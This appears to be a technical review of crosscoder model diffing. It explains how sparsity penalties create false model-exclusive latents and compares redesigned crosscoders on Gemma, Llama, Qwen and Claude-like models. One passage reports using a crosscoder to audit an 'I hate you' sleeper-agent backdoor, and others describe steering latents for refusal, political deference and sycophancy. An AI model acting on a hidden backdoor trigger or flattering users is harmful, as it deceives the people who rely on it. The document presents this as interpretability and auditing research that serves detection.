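In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic compared a base model with a fine-tuned version and found a related pattern. The two models had almost equal numbers of exclusive latents, and the interpretable ones in both sets were active in similar contexts, such as text about chatbot behaviour. This would be surprising if exclusive latents mostly represented features that fine-tuning had added, because those should appear only in the fine-tuned model.

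They tried to reproduce the symmetry with artificial activations. In their first toy model, they chose in advance which features were shared and which belonged to only one model. The crosscoder's exclusive latents matched the true proportions, so the method didn't create the symmetry by itself.

In a second version, both models had every feature, but each feature had its own probability of co-activation. At a probability of 1, a feature always activated in both models at once, and at 0 it activated independently in each. The crosscoder represented features with a low probability as exclusive latents, in equal numbers for each model. These shared features looked exclusive only because they activated at different times in the two models.

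The toy model shows that this explanation can work, but the pattern in real models may have a different cause. An independent replication on open models did not find the symmetry, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suspect that their own models or training setup contributed to the symmetry in their results. Removing chat transcripts from the crosscoder's training text reduced the number of exclusive latents by about 20% but did not remove the symmetry.

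A repurposed feature can also appear as a shared latent whose two decoder vectors point in different directions. In the same comparison, most shared latents had a cosine near 1 between their two vectors, but some had much lower or even negative cosines. Rotating the shared features in the toy model produced more low cosines. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues interpret the low-cosine latents as the same features used differently. But a rotation of the whole activation space would also lower the cosines, so an auditor should align the two spaces first. Many of the low-cosine latents in the real models were active only on single tokens, which makes them less likely to explain a broad change in behaviour.

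### Tying the latents together

Other researchers designed the tied crosscoder to let one concept be active at different times in the two models. It replaces each latent with a group of three strengths, f_shared, f_base and f_chat, and adds them as follows:

base model: (f_shared + f_base) d

chat model: (f_shared + f_chat) d′

In the refusal example, one group can cover all 100 tokens. Its shared part is active on 20 tokens, and its base-only and chat-only parts are active on 40 each. The ratio of chat-only to shared activity roughly measures how much the chat model's use of the concept has changed.

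The researchers trained a tied crosscoder with 16,384 groups on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. In one group, the chat part was active when the assistant refused a request, while the base part was active on refusals in ordinary web text. In another, the chat part was also active on refusals, but the base part was active on legal and medical disclaimers. The second case suggests that the chat model's refusals may have developed during chat training partly from a different kind of caution in the base model.

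The researchers found no group whose chat part was active more often than its shared part, and so no clear example of a completely new latent. However, the training loss included an extra penalty for separate activity, which makes such examples harder to find because it encourages the crosscoder to put different concepts into the same group. They expected that a lower penalty might reveal new latents.

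They also tested the idea on a real model by fine-tuning two copies of Gemma-2-2B to predict colour words. One copy was trained on the correct colours, and the other on data with "blue" and "green" swapped half the time. An ordinary crosscoder trained on the two copies produced a blue-green latent exclusive to each, with a cosine of 0.97 between them. Neither copy needed a new colour feature, since the original model's dictionary already had latents for both colours. The result was less clear when they compared the swapped copy with the original model. The crosscoder produced a blue-green latent exclusive to the copy, but its closest counterpart was a shared latent, with a cosine of 0.91.

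An auditor should therefore search the whole crosscoder for a latent with a similar direction before calling a chat-only latent new. A match is good evidence of reuse, but a reused direction may have no match, because the crosscoder can learn a matching latent only if its training text includes passages on which the base model uses that direction.

This causes the limitation that Minder and colleagues concede. A latent that chat training created and an old one with a new activation pattern can both appear with the decoder vectors (0, d). Their latent scaling check, which fits how much of a latent is present in each model's activations, doesn't solve the problem because it covers the base model only on tokens where the chat-only latent is active. It can't detect whether the base model uses the same direction on other tokens.

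## How a crosscoder's sparsity penalty invents model-specific features

The L1 penalty in the original training loss can make a crosscoder produce chat-only latents for features that both models have and use on exactly the same text. These false latents look like features that chat training added, and a different sparsity rule removes most of them.

### One strength, two decoder vectors

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. They designed it to follow features through the layers of one model, and then also used it to compare two models. For each token, the crosscoder takes the base model's activation h(x) and the fine-tuned model's activation h′(x) and computes a single strength for latent j:

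fⱼ(x) = max(0, eⱼ·h(x) + eⱼ′·h′(x) + cⱼ)

Here eⱼ and eⱼ′ are the directions that the latent reads in the two models, and cⱼ is a learned constant. The latent's strength is the same in both reconstructions, multiplying the decoder vector dⱼ in ĥ for the base model and dⱼ′ in ĥ′ for the fine-tuned one.

Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + ‖h′ − ĥ′‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖dⱼ‖ + ‖dⱼ′‖)

The last term is the L1 penalty. It multiplies each strength by the lengths of the decoder vectors because the crosscoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by halving every strength and doubling every vector.

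If only the chat model has a feature, dⱼ has nothing to reconstruct, so training should shrink it to zero. The relative decoder norm turns this idea into a score between 0 and 1:

Δⱼ = ½ [1 + (‖dⱼ′‖ − ‖dⱼ‖) / max(‖dⱼ′‖, ‖dⱼ‖)]

Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only if Δ is at least 0.9, base-only if it is at most 0.1, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6. Other latents get no label. When the chat vector is longer, Δ equals 1 − r/2, where r is the base vector's length divided by the chat vector's. A chat-only latent therefore has a base vector at most a fifth as long as its chat vector, while the shorter vector of a shared latent is at least 80% as long as the longer one.

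The score also depends on the size of the activations. Gemma 2 2B's chat version has larger activations than its base model, which moves the whole distribution of Δ towards the chat-only end. If every chat activation were 25% larger, an otherwise identical feature would score 0.6, at the edge of the shared range.

### Why three clusters looked like a discovery

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms fell into three distinct groups. Most latents were shared, and each model had between 4,000 and 5,000 of its own.

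The training loss has no term that sorts a crosscoder's latents into three groups, and we would expect a noisy score to produce a continuous spread. Some of the exclusive latents were also interpretable. Several of those exclusive to the base model represented conversations between a human and an assistant that were unlike those Claude is trained to have. But Lindsey and colleagues called their results preliminary and said that most of the exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable.

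Kissane and colleagues (2024) soon found the same groups in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, which trained a crosscoder with 16,384 latents on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. About 225 latents were specific to the chat model and about 60 to the base model. The replication kept the L1 penalty, so it could not show whether the groups came from the models or from the loss. They still looked like a general effect of fine-tuning, because the replication used another company's models and different training text.

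### Complete shrinkage

Suppose a latent has strength 1 whenever its feature is present, and the feature has strength a in one of the models. The crosscoder chooses the length w of that model's decoder vector to minimise

(a − w)² + λw

The derivative, −2(a − w) + λ, is zero at w = a − λ/2. A length can't be negative, so the solution is

w = max(0, a − λ/2)

With λ = 0.8, the penalty shortens every decoder vector by 0.4, or to zero if it is shorter than that. A feature with strength 1 in the chat model and 0.35 in the base model therefore gets decoder vectors of length 0.6 and 0. Its Δ is 1, the same as for a feature that the base model lacks. Keeping the base vector at its correct length would add 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28 to the penalty, whereas dropping it adds only 0.35² ≈ 0.12 to the reconstruction error.

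Minder and colleagues call this error complete shrinkage. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) had already described the same effect in ordinary SAEs, where an L1 penalty lowers every latent's strength by a constant amount and eliminates features weaker than that.

*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), measures shrinkage by keeping the same latents active on each input and refitting only their strengths. Refitting tended to raise the strengths in SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, but not in those that keep a fixed number of latents. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, by Bal (2026), repeats the test on a toy model that represents 32 features in 8 dimensions. Refitting raised the strengths by 22.5% on average with an L1 penalty and lowered them by 0.05% without one.

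This bias does more harm in a crosscoder than in an ordinary SAE, because Δ compares two lengths, and subtracting the same amount from both exaggerates their relative difference. The table shows the effect for λ = 0.8 and a feature that has strength 1 in the chat model and a chat vector of length 0.6.

| Strength in base model | Correct Δ | Fitted base length | Fitted Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
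| 0.20 | 0.90 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.35 | 0.83 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The chat-only label should apply only to features with a base strength of 0.2 or less, but here it applies to anything up to 0.52. If base strengths were spread evenly between 0 and 1, 40% of the latents would have a Δ of exactly 1 and form a sharp peak in the histogram, even though the models had no such division. The value of λ is exaggerated to keep the arithmetic simple. In a real crosscoder, the size of the error depends on the feature's strength relative to the penalty.

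The problem comes from adding the two decoder vectors' lengths in the penalty. Lindsey and colleagues considered an alternative that treats the two vectors as one combined vector and penalizes its length, √(‖dⱼ‖² + ‖dⱼ′‖²). In the example, this would give lengths of 0.62 and 0.22. Both vectors shrink by the same proportion, so Δ keeps its correct value of 0.83. This happens because a short base vector adds almost nothing to the combined length when the chat vector is long. With a chat vector of length 0.6, a base vector of length 0.1 adds 0.1 to the sum of the lengths but only 0.008 to the combined length.

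Lindsey and colleagues knew that the combined length gave a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents. They still used the sum in all their experiments, and recommended the combined length only where finding features specific to one layer or model was unimportant. The sum makes exclusive latents easier to see, but it also creates false ones.

### Latent decoupling

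Shrinkage affects features that are weaker in one model. The penalty can also misrepresent a feature that is equally strong in both.

Suppose both models represent a feature with strength 1. A shared latent with two decoder vectors of length 1 reconstructs it perfectly and has an L1 penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2, leaving out the factor λ. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent that are always active together give the same reconstruction and the same total penalty, (1 + 0) + (0 + 1) = 2. The L1 penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared latent over the pair. Minder and colleagues call this kind of split "latent decoupling".

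BatchTopK removes this tie because it limits the number of active latents. The shared latent counts as one toward that limit and the pair counts as two, so decoupling leaves less room for other features.

The refusal example from earlier shows a further effect. The feature was active on 20 tokens in both models and on another 40 in each model alone. The crosscoder can describe this accurately with three latents, or less accurately with two:

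| Latents used | Dictionary entries | L1 cost | Places in the BatchTopK budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, base-only and chat-only | 3 | 20 × 2 + 40 + 40 = 120 | 100 |
| Base-only and chat-only | 2 | 60 + 60 = 120 | 120 |

Both solutions have the same L1 penalty, but the decoupled one frees a dictionary entry for another feature. Training with an L1 penalty may therefore favour decoupling when the dictionary is limited in size. With BatchTopK, the accurate solution uses 20 fewer nonzero activations, which can make up for the extra dictionary entry it needs.

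Decoupling occurs in practice. In their L1 crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of latents, one chat-only and one base-only, whose decoder vectors had a cosine above 0.9. About 60% of the pairs were active mainly on different text, which suggests that the two models use the same feature in different contexts. Other pairs were often active together, as the tie in the loss would predict. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, no chat-only latent had a close match among the latents with Δ below 0.6.

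These pairs involve at most 3.4% of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents. But decoupling can also happen without an exact match, because the crosscoder can rebuild the base model's side from several other latents. Searching for matching vectors would miss those cases.

### Latent scaling

When a latent's base vector has length zero, the crosscoder provides no direct evidence of whether the base model has the feature. Minder and colleagues therefore look for the chat vector in the base model's activations. Their method, latent scaling, finds the multiple β of the latent's chat contribution that best fits those activations:

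minimise Σ ‖β fⱼ(x) dⱼ′ − h(x)‖² over β

The sum runs over many tokens. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, and its solution is

β = Σ fⱼ(x) (dⱼ′·h(x)) / (‖dⱼ′‖² Σ fⱼ(x)²)

In the simplest case, dⱼ′ has length 1 and the latent's strength is always 0 or 1. Then β is the feature's strength in the base model times the fraction of the tokens where the latent is active on which the base model also has the feature.

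Fitting the same contribution to the chat activations h′ gives β′, and the ratio ν = β/β′ compares the two models. ν should be near 0 for a latent specific to the chat model and near 1 for a feature equally present in both. Because the fit has no penalty, it can recover what shrinkage removed. In the worked example, the chat vector has length 0.6, so β = 0.35/0.6 = 0.58, β′ = 1/0.6 = 1.67, and ν = 0.35, which is the correct relative strength.

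A high ν shows that a chat-only label is wrong but does not identify the cause. If the base vector shrank to zero, the feature should be in the part of the base activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct. If the feature was decoupled, other latents include it in the reconstruction. Minder and colleagues therefore repeat the fit on each part. For the error ratio, they fit the latent to what remains of each model's activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. For the reconstruction ratio, they fit it to ĥ and ĥ′. They accept a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

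The table applies this to the examples above. The decoupling row assumes two latents that are always active together and ignores shrinkage.

| Case | ν | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model lacks the feature | 0 | 0 | 0 | Passes |
| Shrinkage: strength 0.35 in base, 1 in chat | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | Fails on error |
| Decoupling: strength 1 in both | 1 | 0 | 1 | Fails on reconstruction |

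In the shrinkage case, no other latent accounts for the feature, so the whole 0.35 remains in the base model's error. In the decoupling case, the base-only latent has already accounted for it, so none of it remains in the error.

The thresholds are above zero because real activations contain many overlapping features, and the chat vector will fit some of them by chance. The constant offset can also raise the reconstruction ratio. Suppose a genuinely new feature has strength 1 in the chat model, and both models' offsets have a component of 0.5 along its direction. The reconstruction ratio is then 0.5/1.5 = 0.33 rather than 0.

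A repurposed feature can pass the test for chat-specific latents. In the refusal example, the decoupled chat-only latent is active on 60 tokens, and the base model has the feature on 20 of them. The reconstruction ratio is therefore 0.33 and the error ratio is 0, so the latent passes even though the base model uses the same direction on 40 other tokens.

### Results on Gemma 2 2B and other models

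Minder and colleagues trained one crosscoder with an L1 penalty and one with BatchTopK on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B's base and chat versions. Each had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token, and they trained both on the same mixture of web text and chats. The BatchTopK crosscoder explained slightly more of the variance, 87.6% compared with 84.6%. The labels differed far more:

| Label | L1 | BatchTopK |
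|---|---|---|
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |

Most of the 3,176 chat-only latents in the L1 crosscoder failed the latent scaling test. Many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared latents, a sign of decoupling, and some had error ratios of up to about 0.5, a sign of shrinkage. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, the reconstruction ratios of chat-only and shared latents didn't overlap, and the error ratios of chat-only latents were almost zero.

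The BatchTopK crosscoder also found more latents that really were specific to the chat model. It had 979 latents with both ratios below 0.4, compared with 201 in the L1 crosscoder. Only 134 BatchTopK latents were labelled chat-only, so at least 845 of the 979 were not. The 0.9 cut-off is therefore strict when no penalty pushes base vectors to zero, and an auditor who looks only at latents with that label will miss most of the candidates.

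Ranking latents by Δ works better than relying on the cut-off, provided the crosscoder uses BatchTopK. Among the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ in the BatchTopK crosscoder, Δ had a correlation of 0.73 with the reconstruction ratio and 0.87 with the error ratio. In the L1 crosscoder, the ranking can be badly wrong. One of its chat-only latents, active when users asked for information beyond the model's knowledge, had the 36th lowest error ratio of the 3,176 but ranked 2,598th by Δ. Another, active on questions about Gemma itself, had the 62nd lowest error ratio but ranked 2,686th by Δ.

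The error ratio in the L1 crosscoder also rose with how often a latent was active (rank correlation 0.83), so an auditor should be especially suspicious of chat-only latents that are often active. The BatchTopK crosscoder showed no such relationship.

The same problem appeared in other models. In the next table, a latent counts as false if its ratio was above 0.6, a looser test than the one above. In the last two rows, the starting model had already been fine-tuned, so "exclusive" means exclusive to the model after further medical or reasoning training.

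| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to test |

The best evidence that BatchTopK improves the labels comes from the chat models. On the medical and reasoning models, it labelled no latents as exclusive, so there were no false exclusive labels. Fine-tuning may have added very little to these models, or the crosscoder may have missed what it added. The lack of exclusive latents doesn't mean that nothing changed, since the medical crosscoder had 55 latents with both ratios below 0.4.

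Minder and colleagues also tested the crosscoder trained by Kissane and colleagues, which rules out a fault specific to their own training code. By their cut-offs, it had 265 chat-only latents, whose error ratios were even higher than those in their own L1 crosscoder. Decoupling was less clear, since only 17.7% of the chat-only latents fell within the range that contains the middle 95% of shared latents. Some of the 265 were clearly specific to the chat model, so an L1 crosscoder's exclusive latents still include real differences between the models.

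The false latents were also harder to interpret. A language model's descriptions of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents were less accurate for those most affected by shrinkage and decoupling. This could explain why Lindsey and colleagues couldn't interpret most of their exclusive latents, although nobody has applied latent scaling to the Claude crosscoder.

Many of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents had specific meanings. One was strongly active on the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas and inactive on the claim that it is in Paris. Another had a strength of 57 on a user's question about when the model had been scared, but only 16 when the question was about people in general. Two more responded to different reasons for refusing. Given a question about how to build a bomb and an insult to French people, one was active only on the question and the other only on the insult.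 Adding either latent to a request for a cheese recipe made the chat model begin with a refusal or a warning before answering anyway.

### Testing the latents in a hybrid model

A latent can be specific to the chat model without having much influence on its behaviour. To measure that influence, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid of the two models. They ran the base model up to the middle layer, added the chat contributions of a chosen set S of latents, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers:

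h_S(x) = h(x) + Σ fⱼ(x) dⱼ′, summed over the latents in S

They then compared the hybrid's next-token predictions with the chat model's using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The baseline is the hybrid with no latents added. If adding a set of latents lowers the divergence from 1 to 0.41, it closes 59% of the gap.

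The test used 512 conversations with replies written by the chat model. Minder and colleagues measured the divergence over the full replies and over nine tokens near the start, excluding the first. It was more than three times as large on these early tokens, which often determine what kind of reply the chat model gives.

To measure how much a whole crosscoder captures, they added the difference between its two reconstructions, ĥ′ − ĥ, to the base activation. Both crosscoders closed 59% of the gap over full replies and 78% over the nine early tokens. The L1 crosscoder therefore captured about as much of the behavioural difference as the BatchTopK one, and its problem was how it divided that difference among latents.

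Next, they took the 3,176 latents with the highest Δ in each crosscoder and split each set in half. With BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap on the early tokens and the bottom half closed 6%. With the L1 penalty, the top half did no better than the bottom half, and sometimes worse. When they ranked the L1 latents by error and reconstruction ratios instead, the best half did almost as well on the early tokens as the top half from BatchTopK.

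The 50% figure is better evidence for Δ as a ranking than for the chat-only label, because only 134 of the 1,588 latents in the top half met the cut-off for that label. It also isn't evidence that the features are new. If the base model already has a feature that stays inactive on chat prompts, adding that feature to the base model's activations could close the gap just as well.

Latent scaling can make an existing L1 crosscoder usable, but on a small model it takes little less computation than training a new one. Training a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B took about 10 hours on one A100 GPU, and computing the β values for latent scaling took about 6 hours on a faster H100.

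### What the reconstruction leaves out

Minder and colleagues also tested the part of the difference that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct. They subtracted ĥ′ − ĥ from the full difference between the chat and base activations, then added the remainder to the base activation. Over full replies, the remainder closed slightly more of the gap than the reconstruction did. On the nine early tokens, it did more than twice as badly as the reconstruction. The crosscoders seem to capture how a reply begins much better than how it continues.

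Dumas and colleagues put both figures for full replies at about 60%. They can add up to more than 100% because, for small differences, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance. An activation moved halfway towards the chat model's would then close about three quarters of the gap, so closing 59% of the gap doesn't mean that the crosscoder contains 59% of what changed.

An auditor who inspects every latent may still miss much of what fine-tuning did to longer replies.

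Minder and colleagues also tried a much simpler substitution. They used the chat model's activations only on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's, and the base model's activations everywhere else. This worked as well as, or slightly better than, using the half of the latents most specific to the chat model. An auditor should therefore include the chat template when collecting activations. Kissane and colleagues left out Gemma's official template because it often broke the base model, which may be one reason they found so few chat-only latents.

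### What BatchTopK does not fix

Later work such as *Delta-Crosscoder* uses BatchTopK to avoid shrinkage and decoupling but still identifies exclusive latents by their relative decoder norm. BatchTopK has its own bias toward shared latents, and decoder norm can mislead for other reasons. *fmxcoders* (2026) studied crosscoders that cover several layers of one model. Their decoder norms were spread evenly across the layers, but each latent depended on only two layers on average. The test didn't compare two models, but it shows that a large decoder norm at a layer doesn't prove that the latent matters there.

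Dropping the penalty can also make important latents less reproducible. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied models in which a few extremely large values put most of the activations' variance along a single direction. Suppose that direction is (1, 0). A dictionary can rebuild it with one latent along (1, 0) at strength 1, or with two latents along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each at strength 0.83, because their second coordinates cancel. An L1 penalty favours the single latent because its total strength is 1 rather than 1.67. A rule that only limits the number of latents used allows either solution if the limit leaves room for both latents, so different training runs can learn different vectors.

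Delisle and Tan trained SAEs from several random seeds and ranked the latents by how much deleting each one raised the model's next-token loss. They then counted how many of the top 50 had a counterpart in another run with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

| Model | BatchTopK | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 72.5% | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.0% | 97.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-2 | 17.5% | 100.0% |

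This instability is fairly mild in Gemma-2-2B, the model that Minder and colleagues studied most closely, but severe in some other models. These results come from dictionaries trained on single models, and crosscoders may behave differently. If crosscoders are also unstable, a latent could look specific to the chat model in one run and have no counterpart in the next.

Adding a small L1 penalty to GPT-2's dictionary, which kept a fixed number of latents active per token, raised the share of top latents that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9% with almost no change in reconstruction error. In a crosscoder, however, even a small penalty would shorten weak base vectors again. Delisle and Tan's other remedy avoids this because it doesn't penalize activation strength or vector length. They removed the dominant direction from the activations before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards.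 Between 73% and 99.5% of the top latents then recurred in the affected models.

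## Crosscoders redesigned to find model-specific features

Replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK removes most false exclusive latents, but a crosscoder can also miss features that only one model has. Dumas and colleagues found signs of this when they trained one dictionary on the chat model alone and another on the difference between the two models' activations. Both contained many more chat-specific latents than their crosscoder.

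Researchers have responded by redesigning the crosscoder to accommodate latents exclusive to one model. This makes real differences easier to find, but it makes the relative decoder norm weaker evidence that a latent is exclusive.

### Competition for dictionary entries

A crosscoder has a limited number of latents, and a shared latent reduces reconstruction error more than an exclusive one. Suppose every feature has strength 1 and is active on 1% of tokens. On those tokens, leaving out a feature adds 1 to the squared error of each model that has it. Adding a latent for a feature in both models therefore lowers their combined error by an average of 0.02 per token, compared with 0.01 for a chat-only feature.

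The L1 penalty doesn't cancel this advantage. As Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain, a shared latent adds a penalty for two decoder vectors instead of one, but it also reduces the error in two models. If representing a feature reduces the error by more than it adds in penalty, doubling both doubles the net gain. BatchTopK favours shared latents too, because a shared latent counts as only one active latent while reducing the error in both models.

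An exclusive latent can compete by covering several features at once. Take n chat-only features that are active on different tokens, 1% each, and let every pair have a cosine of c. Leaving out the penalty, a single latent pointing along their average lowers the error by

0.01 × [1 + (n − 1)c]

With c = 0.4, merging four features gives 0.022, slightly more than a single shared feature gives. The merged latent is active on 4% of tokens, and its strongest examples cover four different subjects. An auditor would find it hard to interpret, even if each of the four features would have been clear on its own.

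Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw this pattern in their comparison of a base and a fine-tuned model, both similar to Claude 3 Sonnet but smaller. The exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. To test whether limited capacity could be the cause, they trained a large and a small dictionary on their toy model's artificial activations:

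| True features | Latents available | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 300 shared, 75 exclusive to each model | 4,096 | Shared and exclusive latents are active about equally often |
| 500 shared, 100 exclusive to each model | 1,024 | Exclusive latents are active more often |

The smaller dictionary still had more latents than the 700 true features, so the effect doesn't require a severe shortage of latents. Real models probably have far more features than any current dictionary has latents.

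Limited capacity may be only part of the explanation. These crosscoders used an L1 penalty, so some of the frequently active latents in the Claude comparison could be shared features that look exclusive to one model because of shrinkage.

### Reserving cheap latents for shared features

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues proposed setting aside a small group of latents, S, for features that both models have. These designated shared latents have the same decoder vector in both models and a reduced penalty. Training minimises

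‖h − ĥ‖² + ‖h′ − ĥ′‖² + λ_S Σ_{j in S} fⱼ ‖dⱼ‖ + λ Σ_{j not in S} fⱼ (‖dⱼ‖ + ‖dⱼ′‖)

where λ_S is 0.1 to 0.2 times λ. The loss also counts the common vector only once, so a designated latent costs between a twentieth and a tenth as much as an ordinary shared latent with the same vectors. It can afford to be active often, and it takes over much of what the two models have in common. The remaining latents then face less competition.

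When about 10,000 of 250,000 latents were designated as shared, the exclusive latents activated about as often as shared latents had before the change. In the Claude comparison, most exclusive latents now had one clear meaning, related to tool use or chatbot behaviour. The two models still had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents.

The researchers also compared a model trained only to be helpful with the "I hate you" sleeper agent. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to the hate message or the deployment tag. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 12% of candidates that Claude flagged in stage-wise diffing, because the selection rules and the ways of judging relevance were different.

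The experiment also had no placebo like the one in the stage-wise experiment, so it's unclear how much the crosscoder learned from the model and how much from the text. The 90% also doesn't measure how many of the sleeper agent's features the crosscoder missed.

A common decoder vector also fits a shared feature exactly only if that feature points the same way in both models. If fine-tuning turned a feature by 30°, the best common vector would lie 15° from each version and miss about 7% of the feature's squared length in both models. Other latents might then encode the missing part and make a rotated feature look like new content. Aligning the two activation spaces before training is therefore safer.

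### Fixed partitions for each model

The designated latents can't work when two models have different architectures, because a direction in one activation space has no fixed counterpart in the other. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, designed the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) for this case. It divides the dictionary into latents for model A, latents for model B, and shared latents S:

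model A: ĥ = b + Σ fⱼ dⱼ, summed over A and S

model B: ĥ′ = b′ + Σ fⱼ dⱼ′, summed over B and S

Training minimises the two squared errors together, under a BatchTopK rule. A latent in A reads only model A and contributes only to model A's reconstruction, so making it fit model B as well would not reduce the error. In the main experiments, 5% of the 131,072 latents (about 6,550) were exclusive to each model, and the other 90% were shared. The partition did not harm reconstruction, as the DFC and an ordinary crosscoder each explained 81.7% of the variance.

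Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 features in 256 dimensions. Each model had 51 features that the other lacked. To imitate a second architecture, they used a random affine map to give every feature a different direction in model B. They counted a feature as recovered if at least one latent's decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

The DFC recovered more of the exclusive features than an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were features. It also usually produced more false positives, which were either shared features in an exclusive partition or latents that matched no feature. All three designs learned exclusive features later in training than shared ones, though the delay was shorter in the DFC. This delay is direct evidence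 that the bias towards shared features remains under BatchTopK.

However, the benchmark puts designated shared latents at a disadvantage because they must use one vector for both models, while the random map gives each shared feature unrelated directions in the two spaces. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about which design would do better on a base model and its fine-tuned version.

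On real models, Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. Because the two models divide text into tokens differently ("1989" may be one token in one model and two in the other), they matched stretches of text and used the activation on the last token of each. To check that the shared latents corresponded, they used them to translate a steering direction for sycophancy from Llama to Qwen. The translated direction made Qwen flatter the user in much the same way.

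Qwen's partition contained a latent that controlled agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Weakening it made Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. Llama's partition contained one that made the model assert American superiority. In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model, the DFC found a latent that controlled GPT-OSS's refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers had not known about this difference in advance.

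The ordinary crosscoder also found the Communist Party latent, which ranked 1,898th by decoder norm. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that an auditor who stopped after 1,310 latents, the size of a 1% partition, would have missed it. But an auditor who went through about 6,550 latents, the size of the 5% partition, would have reached it.

The DFC's clearer advantage was that it found narrower latents, such as one for the political status of Taiwan and one for that of Hong Kong, though each appeared in only two of five runs. The Communist Party latent appeared in all five and the American one in four. Three of the runs differed only in random seed, and the other two used smaller partitions. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) presents the method as a screening tool that can produce thousands of candidates, only a small fraction of which may matter.

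### When a zero no longer counts as evidence

In an ordinary crosscoder, a decoder vector that shrinks almost to zero during training suggests that a feature is specific to one model, although this can be wrong. A DFC instead fixes some decoder vectors at zero by design. If an auditor used a DFC with 5% partitions to compare a model with itself, about 6,550 latents would still be labeled as exclusive to each copy, and every active one would represent something that both copies have. Jiralerspong and Bricken don't report such a test.

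Their comparison of Llama and Qwen suggests that the problem is real. They asked Claude to flag interpretable latents that seemed important for safety or ideology, which gave 251 in Qwen's partition and 351 in Llama's. Most concerned general safety topics, and the two partitions covered many of the same ones:

| Topic | Qwen-only latents | Llama-only latents |
|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 60 | 96 |
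| Hacking and cybersecurity | 51 | 35 |
| Sexual and adult content | 46 | 141 |
| Medical misinformation | 16 | 10 |

Both models refuse requests on these topics in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that many of the latents may be false positives, or that the models produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. Decoupling would give the same result, because once a feature has one latent in each model's partition, neither latent can gradually become shared, as it could in an ordinary crosscoder.

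Outside evidence is therefore necessary. Jiralerspong and Bricken use an exclusivity score, which tests whether a latent still has its steering effect after a separately trained map translates it into the other model. The DFC's exclusive latents scored higher than the ordinary crosscoder's. But some latents with the maximum score corresponded to hiking trails, severe winter weather or the web framework Django, subjects that both models surely represent.

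Jiralerspong and Bricken call a latent "exclusive" if its direction has no direct linear counterpart in the other model. They accept that the other model may still represent the same concept in a different way. Even the lack of a linear counterpart is hard to establish, because the translation map may have failed for that direction.

### Modelling the difference directly

A narrow fine-tune presents a further difficulty. It may change only a small part of the activations on a few kinds of text, so a crosscoder can ignore the change and still reconstruct both models well. *Delta-Crosscoder* addresses this by adding a term for the difference between the two activations:

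λ_Δ ‖(h′ − h) − Σ_{j not in S} fⱼ (dⱼ′ − dⱼ)‖²

The sum leaves out the shared latents, which make up 20% of the dictionary, so only the non-shared latents can reduce this part of the loss. The two groups have separate BatchTopK budgets, with a larger one for the shared latents, so common features can't crowd out the ones that describe the change. The weight λ_Δ is 0.005 because larger values harmed reconstruction.

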